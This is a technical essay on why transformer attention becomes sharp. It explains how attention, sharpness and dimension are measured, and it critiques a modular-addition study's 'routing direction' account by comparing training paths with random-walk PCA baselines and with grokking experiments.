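# Sharp attention in transformers as saturation along a few routing directions

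## How attention weights are computed, and how sharpness and dimension are measured

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their characteristic part is attention: at each position the network takes a weighted average of information from other positions, usually the earlier ones, and works out the weights afresh for every text. The unit that computes one such set of weights is an attention head, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. In an untrained head the weights are fairly even. In a trained one they often aren't: nearly all the weight sits on one token, or on a few, and the rest of the text contributes almost nothing. That condition is *sharp attention*. (The word "weight" does double duty in this field. Attention weights are the proportions in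 the average; a network's weights are its learned parameters.)

Why training produces sharp attention is an open question. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, studied small models learning modular addition and attributed sharp attention to saturation along a few "routing" directions. Roughly, this means that training keeps pushing the parameters in the same few directions until the attention cannot get any sharper. Other researchers use different measurements and propose different causes. Comparing these explanations requires some arithmetic first, because "sharp" and "low-dimensional" each have several definitions in this literature, which can give very different numbers for the same matrix.

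### From tokens to attention logits

The network represents each token as a vector of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector starts as a learned embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

A head uses three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to turn a token's vector in the residual stream into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query comes from the position that is collecting information, and the keys and values come from the positions it can collect from. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each independently adds its result to the residual stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the original transformer, which had token vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, with 64 numbers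 in each query and key.

Write q for the query, kⱼ for the key at position j, and d for the head dimension (64 in that model). The *attention logit* is the score

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

and the softmax function turns the row of logits belonging to one query into weights that are positive and add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and passes the average through an output matrix. Adding 5 to every logit in the row multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount, so the weights don't change. They depend only on the differences between logits. The difference that matters most here is the *logit gap*, which is the difference between the highest logit and the others in its row.

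Dividing by √d affects sharpness because it shrinks the logits. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that queries and keys with many components would otherwise produce large dot products and push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. If the components of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. For d = 64, the standard deviation is 8, and dividing by √64 brings it back to 1. This calculation assumes that queries and keys are unrelated, so the logits can still grow large once training has aligned certain queries with certain keys.

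Queries and keys are only intermediate steps, and one can do without them. If x is the residual-stream vector at the querying position and y the vector at another position, then q = W_Q x and k = W_K y, so

s = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y / √d.

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. The head's logits depend only on the token vectors and the matrix in the brackets, called the *query-key matrix*. In the original transformer this matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, but its rank (how many independent directions it responds to) is at most 64, because the head's query and key vectors have only 64 components each. Every head is therefore low-rank by construction, so training can be said to have made a head low-dimensional only if its dimension is well below the head dimension.

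Rotary position encoding, which is common in current models, makes the linear map depend on the tokens' positions, so the logits carry positional information that is absent from the residual stream (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Many models also normalise the vectors before applying W_Q and W_K. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, leaving only a rescaling that differs from token to token.

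To see where a logit comes from, split the query-key matrix by singular value decomposition into a sum of simple pieces. Piece i has a strength σᵢ (the singular value), a unit direction uᵢ on the query side and a unit direction vᵢ on the key side, and

√d · s = Σᵢ σᵢ (x·uᵢ)(vᵢ·y).

If the querying token has a positive component along uᵢ, moving another token's vector along vᵢ raises that token's logit, at a rate that increases with σᵢ. So vᵢ is a *routing direction* in activation space, the space of token vectors. A routing direction can also be in weight space. If the tokens stay fixed and the query-key matrix changes by Δ, the logit changes by xᵀΔy/√d, and Δ is a routing direction if this raises some tokens' logits relative to others'. Xu's directions are in weight space, while much of the other work concerns activation space. The two are easy to confuse because people use the same words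 for both.

In an example from Kamath and colleagues, several directions contribute to one attention score. When a passage about "Aunt Mary Sue" breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". Two pairings independently raise the score of the earlier "Sue": a "Mary" feature on the query side with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on both sides. The crossed pairings contribute little, so the pattern of scores has rank at least two and a single direction could not have produced it. Kamath and colleagues add that such pairings explain the score but only part of the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of competing tokens.

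### Saturation

Xu's experiments use sequences of 32 tokens. If one token in a row of that length has the highest score and the other 31 are tied at g below it, the top token's weight is p = exp(g) / (exp(g) + 31). The slope, or the rate at which p rises with g, is p(1−p).

| Logit gap g | Leader's weight p | Slope p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
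| 6 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Widening the gap from 2 to 4 raises the leader's weight by 45 percentage points, but widening it from 6 to 8 adds only 6, because the leader already holds nearly all the weight. *Saturation* is the state at the bottom of the table, where the output is so close to picking a single token that larger logits barely change it. The leader's weight rises fastest, by 0.25 per unit of gap, when it is exactly half (g ≈ 3.4). Once the leader is far ahead, each further unit of gap divides this rate by about 2.7.

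The slope is also small in the top row, where nothing has saturated and the leading key has 1/32 of the weight, the same as every other key. So identifying saturation requires looking at the weight as well as the gradient.

The gradient fades because the chain rule multiplies the updates to W_Q and W_K by the derivatives of the attention weights with respect to the logits. For two different tokens i and j, the derivative of i's weight with respect to j's logit is −pᵢpⱼ, and the derivative with respect to i's own logit is pᵢ(1−pᵢ). When one weight is near 1 and the others are near 0, all of these derivatives are near 0. *Echo* (2026), a paper on an alternative to storing keys and values, gives the derivative of a whole head's output with respect to the query as VᵀSK/√d, where V and K hold the values and keys and S is the matrix of the derivatives above. As S goes to zero, so does any gradient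 that passes through it. The gradient for the value matrix W_V passes through p instead of S, so a saturated head can keep changing what it copies long after its attention pattern has nearly stopped changing.

The same reasoning applies to sharp attention on a few tokens, but only to the split between those tokens and the rest. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) proves that if m of n tokens each score at least Δ above all the others, the others share at most (n−m)·exp(−Δ)/m of the weight. (With m = 1, n = 32 and Δ = 8, the bound is 0.0104, close to the exact figure of 0.0103 in the example above.) The slopes between the leading group and the rest also shrink like exp(−Δ). Slopes within the group need not shrink. Two tokens tied at the top with half the weight each have a slope of 0.25, the largest possible. Such a head is saturated in which pair it attends to, but small changes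 in score can still shift weight between the two tokens.

Small gradients also mislead people who use gradients to measure influence. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by attending to the token that followed the current token last time. If the head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated and the gradient on the key is small, so a gradient-based method for finding influential tokens will give little credit to the token that mattered most.

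A logit cannot exceed the largest singular value of the query-key matrix times the lengths of the two token vectors, divided by √d. For the gap between logits to become large, either the matrix or the vectors must grow, unless the logits are well below this bound and the vectors change direction to approach it. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) argues that growth in the singular values of the attention projections can widen the logit gaps until attention is nearly one-hot, with almost all of it on one token. As a remedy, it considers forcing the columns of the weight matrices to stay perpendicular and of unit length. This stops the matrices from producing arbitrarily large gaps for inputs of limited size, but long input vectors can still saturate attention.

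### Measuring sharpness

The most common measure of sharpness is entropy, H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, in nats. It is zero when one token has all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. In the 32-token example, it falls from 3.47 to 3.26, 1.90, 0.50 and 0.09 as the gap goes from 0 to 8 in steps of 2. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to picture because it is roughly the number of tokens attended to, which falls from 32 to 26, 6.7, 1.7 and 1.1 over the same gaps.

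Some evidence links attention entropy to how many attention scores a model needs to perform well. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measured the share of attention scores a model must keep to reach 95% of its ordinary performance on several categories of task. Categories with higher average entropy needed a larger share, with a correlation of 0.85.

Raw entropies are hard to compare between rows of different lengths, because the maximum entropy of a row of n tokens is ln n. An entropy of 3.47 nats is the maximum for a row of 32 tokens and means that attention is uniform. In a row of 8,192 tokens the maximum is 9.01, and an entropy of 3.47 is quite selective, equivalent to attending evenly to 32 tokens and ignoring the rest. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, therefore divide the entropy by ln n to remove what they call its "mechanical growth"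 with context. On that scale the short row scores 1.00 and the long one 0.39. The maximum can also differ between models given prompts of the same length. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), some models attend over the whole prompt, while the cross-attention of another type covers only one region of it, so their raw entropies can't be compared directly.

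Dividing by ln n gives entropy the same maximum at every length, but the result still depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the top token's logit is 6 above the others, which are all tied. With 32 tokens, the top token gets 0.93 of the weight and the normalised entropy is 0.14. With 8,192 tokens and the same gap, it gets 0.05 and the normalised entropy is 0.97. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows more generally that if the logits stay within fixed bounds, softmax attention approaches maximum entropy as the text gets longer. Differences in normalised entropy across lengths therefore reflect both how a head scores tokens and how many tokens there are, so comparisons at one fixed length are safer.

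Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models of 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens (8K), then measured how attention entropy changed for the same query tokens in longer texts. In a model with ordinary full attention, the average absolute change was 0.71 nats at 16K, 1.66 at 32K and 2.64 at 64K. If the context visible to those queries grows in proportion to the text, the maximum possible entropy rises by 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats, a little less than the measured change each time. Assuming the measured changes were mostly increases, attention in this model became more diffuse even after allowing for the higher maximum.

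A more basic limitation is that entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the weight, so shuffling the weights among the tokens leaves H unchanged. Hu and colleagues give an example with two architectures that restrict each query to a limited number of blocks of text. At 32K, entropy had drifted by 0.22 nats in Native Sparse Attention and 0.15 in HiLS, so both were stable. Yet Native Sparse Attention scored only 25% at retrieving one planted fact from the text, while HiLS scored 100%. Much of the difference came from whether the block containing the fact was ranked first.

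The measured entropy also depends on whether attention is averaged across heads first. Li and colleagues average the attention of all the heads in a layer and then compute the entropy of the average, whereas *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* computes the entropy of each head separately. Averaging first can make a layer of perfectly sharp heads look diffuse. If two heads each put all their attention on a different token, each has entropy 0, but their average has entropy ln 2 = 0.69. With 32 such heads, the average would have entropy ln 32 = 3.47.

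The second measure, top-1 weight, is the largest weight in the row. It is easier to interpret than entropy but carries less information. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports both for small transformers that read text 128 characters at a time. In the middle layers, the average top-1 weight was 0.51 and the average entropy was 1.53 nats. If the other 49% of the weight had been spread evenly over the remaining 127 characters, the entropy would have been about 3. Most of that 49% must therefore have been on a few characters, which top-1 weight alone would not show.

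The third kind of measure concerns attention sinks, tokens (usually the first in the text) that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. A *sink ratio* is the share of a model's heads that pass some test for having a sink, and the tests differ. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives a threshold rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all queries exceeds τ times the average token's total, with τ set, for example, to 1,000. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so the average total is also 1, and a sink must receive a total of more than 1,000. This is impossible in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, and in a text of 4,096 tokens it requires an average of more than 24% of each query's weight. The survey also cites a much looser criterion, by which the first token often receives the largest weight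 in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The largest weight in a long row can be small, so a sink ratio is hard to interpret without its definition.

### Measuring dimension

Suppose a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, whose squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1. If the rows of the matrix are data points with the mean subtracted, these squares are proportional to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. The matrix has rank 4, but two of the four directions are weak, and there are several ways to discount them when measuring the matrix's dimension.

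The *participation ratio* is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 22² / (256 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 484/274 ≈ 1.8. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank. For example, n equal eigenvalues give a ratio of n, and weakening any one of them lowers it a little. A weight matrix has no covariance of its own, so *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses squared singular values in place of the eigenvalues.

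*r90* is the number of principal components needed to explain at least 90% of the variance. The first component explains 16/22 = 73% of the variance and the first two together explain 20/22 = 91%, so r90 is 2.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), *The Effective Rank*, introduced *effective rank* to extend rank to values between the whole numbers. To calculate it, each singular value is divided by their sum, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting proportions. For proportions of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.21 and the effective rank is 3.4. This is the same calculation as exp(H) for attention, with singular values in place of attention weights.

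The same matrix therefore has 1.8, 2 or 3.4 dimensions, depending on the measure. Papers also name these measures differently. Xu calls r90 "effective rank", and *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) calls the same count "PCA-based effective dimensionality". *Style or Content?* (2026) uses Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula but applies it to eigenvalues, which gives 2.3 for this example. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, count the directions needed for 99% of the squared singular values, which here means all four.

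| Measure, for singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.8 |
| r90 | 2 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.3 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.4 |
| Directions for 99% of the squared values | 4 |

The disagreement is tolerable with four singular values but not with a long tail of small ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) warns that participation ratio and effective rank diverge in that case, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a participation ratio of 4.0, an effective rank of 89 and an r90 of 81. An author could truthfully describe it as four-dimensional or as nearly ninety-dimensional, so whether a matrix counts as "low-dimensional" depends on the chosen measure as much as on the matrix.

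None of these measures changes when every singular value is multiplied by the same factor. They therefore can't detect growth in the matrix's overall size, which is one of the leading candidates for the cause of sharp attention. In the 32-token example, making the query-key matrix four times as large, with the token vectors unchanged, raises the gap from 2 to 8 and the leader's weight from 0.19 to 0.99, but the participation ratio, r90 and effective rank stay the same.

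### Three things that can be low-dimensional

Researchers apply these measures to three objects, the first two in weight space and the third in activation space. The first is the *training path*, the sequence of parameter values that a model passes through during training. Xu measured it by saving a weight matrix at regular intervals, flattening each copy into a vector, and running a principal component analysis on the vectors. The second is the query-key matrix of a trained head and its singular values. The third is the set of query and key vectors that a head produces on real text.

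Low dimension by one of these measures doesn't imply low dimension by the others. If training only multiplies a query-key matrix by a growing number, the matrix follows a straight path, which has dimension one, but the matrix itself can have its full rank of 64 throughout. If the matrix instead has rank one at every moment but its single pair of directions keeps turning, the path can span many dimensions. Attention can sharpen in both cases.

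How a head's logits vary depends on the token vectors as well as on the singular values of its matrix. A head whose singular values are all equal will still produce logits that vary in only a few ways if the token vectors of real text lie mostly along a few directions. A matrix can also have one singular value much larger than the rest that has no effect on attention. If every token in the text has the same component along the corresponding key-side direction, that term adds the same amount to every logit in the row and the softmax cancels it, so the weaker directions determine the attention weights.

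Measurements of keys alone, or of queries alone, have a further weakness. Multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10. (With rotary encoding one would have to rescale coordinates in pairs.) No dot product changes, so no attention weight changes either. But if the 64 coordinates of the keys were uncorrelated and had equal variance to begin with, the participation ratio of the key cloud has just dropped from 64 to 2.6, while that of the queries has hardly moved. Training doesn't rescale coordinates at will like this, so a steady change in key dimension over a run may well carry information. On its own, though, it doesn't determine what the attention is doing. Gupta and colleagues sensibly keep three sets of figures apart: participation ratios of the query and key vectors, effective ranks of the weight matrices, and effective ranks of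 QKᵀ. (Despite the similar name, QKᵀ is the table of scores for one particular text. It is not the query-key matrix.)

Subtracting the mean key from every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it shifts all the logits in a row by the same amount, which has no effect on the softmax. Subtracting the mean query can change the weights, because it removes the mean query's dot product with each key. That dot product contributes to the key's logit whatever the current query is, and a large enough contribution would make a head attend to the same token all the time.

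### Four readings

Sharp attention has several proposed explanations, and more than one may be right, for different heads or at different stages of training. On the growth reading, the directions that separate favoured tokens from the others settle early, and training then mainly increases the size of the parameters or vectors along them until the softmax saturates. On the narrowing-spectrum reading, which Gupta and colleagues support, the keys contract into fewer dimensions, so the scores depend on fewer independent patterns and attention becomes more peaked. On the default-token reading, which Su and colleagues discuss for sinks, a head learns to put surplus weight on a fixed token that carries little information, because the weights have to add up to one even when no token is relevant. On the selection reading, which fits the findings of Lee and colleagues, attention is sharp because particular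 features of the query match particular features of one key, in low-rank subspaces of activation space, and that key belongs to the token whose content the task requires.

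## The modular-addition study and what a random walk would show

The growth reading comes from one study of very small models. Its evidence is two curves, one showing the number of dimensions in the training path and the other the entropy of attention. Xu used them to explain sharp attention as "saturation along routing coordinates". But neither curve measures a routing direction, and a random walk with modest drift would produce a similar dimension count.

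### The task and the two curves

Each input has 32 tokens, including one to six special markers. The token right after each marker is a number from 0 to C−1, where C is 8 or 16, and the model has to output the sum of these numbers modulo C. For example, if C = 8 and the marked numbers are 3, 7, 2 and 6, the answer is 18 mod 8 = 2. All the other tokens are random filler, so attention should go to the marked numbers.

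The models have token vectors of width 128. Most of the results concern attention-only models, which lack MLP layers (feed-forward blocks that process each token separately). An attention-only layer has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and the output matrix W_O, each with 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. Xu trained the models with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from up to 20 random starting points, saving the weights every 100 steps. Each matrix therefore follows a path in 16,384 dimensions during training, and Xu calls the span of the path's leading principal components the "execution manifold", or execution subspace.

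The count, r90, was small. Xu reports it as 3–4 in the abstract and 3–5 in the results for the four matrices, but 2–3 in a figure caption. It was consistently lower for W_V and W_O than for W_Q and W_K. Preliminary runs on modular multiplication gave 4–6. The paths settled into these few dimensions within the first 20–30% of training, and the subspace's orientation differed for each starting point.

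Standard models with MLP layers showed no clear collapse, and they generalised worse on a comparable training budget. Taken at face value, this result limits the description to transformers without MLP layers, which hardly anyone uses outside research.

The second curve shows attention entropy at the last token. It starts high, with attention spread fairly evenly, then drops smoothly early in training. For comparison, a head that attended equally to four marked values would have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats, and uniform attention would have 3.47 nats.

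### From timing to a mechanism

The dimension count stabilises early, and attention sharpens at around the same time. From this timing, Xu concludes that once the weights have collapsed onto a few directions, further movement along them makes attention increasingly sharp.

But most things in a training run change early. The loss in these runs converges by about step 5,000, and accuracy climbs to 100%. I would expect the same coincidence in timing if growing weights or a narrowing query-key spectrum were the cause.

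Part of the conclusion is also true almost by construction. Attention changes during training because the weights change (including the token embeddings), and the execution subspace is defined as the one containing most of the change in the attention weights. Whatever sharpens attention is therefore likely to look like movement along that subspace. A stronger conclusion would require identifying particular routing directions and showing that attention saturates along them.

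Xu gives no formula or procedure for identifying the routing directions, and the paper uses "routing" in two senses. In the account of attention, the routing coordinates are in weight space and lie within the execution subspace. In the experiments with sparse autoencoders (networks that re-describe a model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features), "routing structure" means auxiliary information in activation space that is distinct from execution.

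The paper also doesn't measure saturation. Doing so would require the logit gaps or the slopes of the softmax, and entropy alone doesn't determine either. For example, a head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens has low entropy but isn't saturated between them.

A further complication is that Xu analyses W_Q and W_K separately, while the logits depend on their product. Suppose training moves W_Q by a along a direction U, and W_K by b along a direction V. The query-key matrix becomes

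(W_Q + aU)ᵀ(W_K + bV) = W_QᵀW_K + a·UᵀW_K + b·W_QᵀV + ab·UᵀV.

The effect of moving along U depends on the current W_K. The same direction in W_Q could raise a token's logit early in training and lower it later, so a principal component of the path of W_Q isn't necessarily a routing direction.

A direct test would take little work, since the saved weights already exist. Xu could move a trained model's W_Q back along a candidate direction by some fraction of the distance it has travelled, recompute the attention weights, and then repeat this with W_Q moved the same distance beyond its final position. If the head is saturated along that direction, moving back far enough should soften attention, and moving forward should change almost nothing. Moving W_Q the same distance in a random direction would serve as the control. Xu reports no experiment that moves or removes a routing coordinate and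 then measures attention.

Such a test might fail even though the leading components hold most of the variance. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which they optimised a single input vector until a frozen language model reproduced a given text from it. As they lengthened the text one token at a time, the vector followed a low-dimensional path. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 83 components explained 99% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional space. But when the vector was rebuilt from that many components, the model no longer reproduced the text near-perfectly, and substantially more components were needed to restore this. Equally good solutions reached from the same start with different learning rates were also far apart and nearly perpendicular. They conclude that the low dimension is a property of the optimisation path, not of the set of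 solutions. Weight matrices may behave differently, but the same distinction applies to them.

Two other experiments in Xu's paper don't measure attention. In one, Xu updated a model on two batches of data in both orders. More than 92% of the difference between the resulting weights, called the commutator, lay outside the execution subspace. In the other, Xu switched off autoencoder features that correlated with the number or position of the markers, and accuracy barely changed.

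The commutator experiment does include a good control. Xu compared the execution subspace with random subspaces of the same size, because K random directions in a space of P dimensions capture about √(K/P) of the length of any given vector. The execution subspace captured 9.7 times as much of the commutator as the random subspaces early in training and 2.1 times as much late. This control wouldn't work for r90, because every path lies closer to its own principal components than to random directions, even if the path is pure noise. The right comparison for r90 is with a random path.

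### Principal components of pure noise

Researchers had found low-dimensional training paths well before Xu. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) reported in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that two dimensions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the training paths of image classifiers, and they called the paths very low-dimensional. How much of the variation would two dimensions capture if a path had no structure?

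Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out the answer in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus an independent random step. Suppose the steps have length one on average. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly perpendicular. Positions 40 and 60 share only the first 40 steps, so their dot product is about 40. In general, the dot product of the positions at times s and t is about the smaller of s and t.

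The component variances depend only on these dot products, so the direction of the noise drops out. What remains is a fixed matrix that depends on time alone. After subtracting the mean position, its eigenvectors are cosine waves in time, and for a long walk of n steps the k-th eigenvalue is approximately n²/(π²k²). The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k explains a share

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance.

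| Component | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 15% | 76% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 87% |
| 5 | 2% | 89% |
| 6 | 2% | 91% |

A pure random walk in thousands or millions of dimensions therefore has an r90 of 6. Its first two components account for 76% of the variance, well inside the range that Li and colleagues reported for real networks.

Even a short random walk gives a low r90. The exact eigenvalues for a finite number of snapshots give 5 for 10 snapshots and 6 for 20 or more. These values require many more dimensions than snapshots, which Xu's runs easily satisfy, with 16,384 entries per matrix and 50 snapshots by the time the loss converged. The noise also has to spread over many more directions than there are snapshots, and r90 tends to be lower still if it doesn't. Comparing r90 with 16,384 also exaggerates the collapse, because 50 snapshots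 with their mean subtracted can span at most 49 dimensions.

The early levelling-off of the dimension count, which is half of Xu's timing argument, may have the same explanation. In later papers Xu computes such curves at each point from all the snapshots saved up to then. The r90 of a random walk, computed that way, starts at 1, reaches 5 by the tenth snapshot and then stays at 6. The count would therefore level off early whether or not the model had learned anything.

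Xu's counts of 3–5 are below 6, so the paths are probably not driftless random walks. This is expected, because training lowers the loss, which generally means some persistent movement in a useful direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that with a constant drift and enough steps, the first component picks out the drift, while the remaining components behave like a random walk without drift.

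I calculate how much drift a random walk would need to reach Xu's numbers. Let R be the typical distance the walk covers by chance and D the distance it covers by steady drift over the same period. Around the mean position, the random part contributes a variance of R²/6 and the drift contributes D²/12. Adding the drift to the matrix of dot products and recomputing the eigenvalues gives the following.

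| Drift distance D as a multiple of R | Share of first component | r90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 5 |
| 1 | 74% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 81% | 3 |
| 2 | 87% | 2 |

Noise plus a straight drift of about half to one and a half times the random distance gives an r90 of 3 to 5, so the count alone is weak evidence for a special subspace in which the model computes. The differences between Xu's figures also matter, because the table shows that an r90 of 2 requires about four times as much drift as an r90 of 5.

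Real networks fit the noise-plus-drift picture reasonably well. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. The variances of its trajectory's principal components generally matched those of a random walk, except for the first component, which dominated, particularly at the end of training. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) found much the same in smaller networks. Movement along the first component was close to linear, a "drift mode", while the other components looked like random walks and had a negligible effect on the weights. In one of those networks, the linear trend lasted for about 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and then broke down.

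A low count isn't inevitable, though. If something pulls the walk back towards a centre, as the slope of the loss does near a minimum, the effect of earlier steps on its position gradually fades. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that many components then have similar shares of the variance. This happened by the middle of training in a linear model they trained on small images, except in the first component. An r90 of 3 to 5 therefore shows that the weights were still drifting during the period covered by the snapshots, rather than fluctuating around one point for most of it.

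The theory also predicts that a random walk's coordinate along component k, plotted against time, is a cosine with k half-waves. Plotting one coordinate against another gives looping figures known as Lissajous curves. If the second, third and fourth components of Xu's paths followed these cosines, they would mostly reflect the passage of time. If one of them instead tracked the logit gap between marked and unmarked tokens, that would be evidence for a routing direction. Xu doesn't report either comparison.

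### The comparison with a random walk in the grokking papers

Xu did compare training paths with random walks in follow-up work, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). Xu trained small transformers on six operations in arithmetic modulo 97. Four of them showed grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite abruptly, starts to get new examples right. In those runs, the first component alone held 68–83% of the variance of the attention matrices' paths, 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk null model.

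How strong this evidence is depends on the null model. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes it as synthetic paths whose steps have the same lengths as the real ones but random directions. Such paths have no drift, so the comparison rejects the hypothesis that training has no preferred direction, but leaves open whether training does more than combine a steady drift with random steps. By the arithmetic in the table above, a steady drift of 0.7 to 1.65 times the random distance is enough to put 68–83% of the variance in the first component.

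The large number of standard deviations adds less evidence than it seems to. In high dimensions, random walks of a given length all have nearly the same component shares, so the null model's spread is small and even a modest excess equals many standard deviations. If the null share was near the theoretical 61%, the excess was between 7 and 22 percentage points.

One source of drift is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Both grokking papers apply it through AdamW, an optimiser that also averages past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The main arithmetic runs use a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, so the shrinkage multiplies the weights by 0.999 per step. By the time modular addition groks, at around step 2,900, this alone has reduced the contribution of the initial weights to about 5% of its original size. The path thus includes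 a long movement along a fixed line from the initial weights towards zero, and a fair null model would have to include this movement because it is unrelated to arithmetic.

Runs without weight decay ought to help separate the two, but their results differ between experiments. In Xu's arithmetic experiments, the first component also held a moderately high share of the variance in these controls. The *Early-Warning Signals* experiments used two other tasks: SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck, where it tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. There Xu found 70–90% of the variance in the first component for runs that grokked and only 15–30% for the controls. The control figures are far below the 61% expected from a random walk, so those weights can't have been following one either.

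Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, found the reverse. Models trained on three arithmetic operations at once had about 50–55% in the first component when they grokked, and about 70–80% when they were trained without weight decay and never generalised. Xu's explanation is that memorising follows a simpler path. If that is right, a concentrated path can't be a sign that a model has found the computation it needs.

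The timing also varies. On Dyck, the first component's share began to fall before the model generalised, dropping from about 87% to 52%. On SCAN, the share kept rising through the transition. An argument based on the timing of a dimension curve, like the one about attention in the modular-addition study, would have led to opposite conclusions on these two tasks.

All the grokking models have MLP layers, yet their attention matrices still follow concentrated paths. On SCAN and Dyck, Xu measured 70–85% in the first component for the attention matrices and 40–60% for the MLP matrices. In the modular-addition study, however, adding MLP layers destroyed the collapse. The optimiser, the weight decay and the tasks all differed between the studies, and any of them might explain the discrepancy. Weight decay is a plausible cause because it pulls every matrix along a fixed line, but finding out would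 require training the same model on the same task with and without each ingredient.

### Interventions on the gradient

The grokking papers report one intervention in addition to correlations. Xu took 16 principal directions from the path of an earlier run, then retrained and split each gradient into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them. From step 500 on, Xu multiplied the perpendicular part by 1−s.

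At s = 0.75, grokking came 600–800 steps later than normal, a delay of 20–25%. At s = 1, with the perpendicular part removed, none of the 12 runs grokked. Repeating the experiment with 16 random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps at intermediate strengths, though at full strength it also prevented grokking. Xu takes this as evidence that specific learned directions matter causally.

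The result is hard to read as support for the execution subspace, because the intervention restricts movement outside the subspace and leaves movement inside it alone. If the useful learning took place inside the subspace, a model confined to it should still have grokked, but it did not. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu draws the more natural conclusion that the perpendicular part of the gradient is necessary for grokking.

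The random control is also weaker than it looks. Sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so with s = 0.75 the intervention divides nearly the whole gradient by four. AdamW divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which almost completely cancels a constant factor. I would therefore expect no delay in the random control, whatever role the learned directions play. With the principal directions, the intervention instead changes the balance between two sizeable parts of the gradient. A better control would use 16 directions that carry as much of the gradient as the principal directions do but don't come from the principal components of the path.

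On the other two tasks, removing the perpendicular part slowed learning without stopping it. SCAN took about 2.3 times as long as the fastest normal run, and Dyck took about 50% longer. Xu also pushed the weights along the commutator direction, which halved the time to grokking on Dyck but prevented grokking on SCAN within the training budget. Such pushes had made no difference in the arithmetic runs. All of these experiments measure the step at which the model generalises.

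### Larger models and a different baseline

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) extended the analysis to a 51-million-parameter language model trained with AdamW on simple children's stories. The first component accounted for 78–81% of the squared movement in every block, and Xu describes the path as overwhelmingly one-dimensional.

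This analysis doesn't subtract the mean position, so the 61% figure is the wrong comparison. Without centring, component k of a random walk that starts at the origin has a share of 8/(π²(2k−1)²), which gives 81% for the first component, 9% for the second and 3% for the third. A walk with no drift would therefore match Xu's figure.

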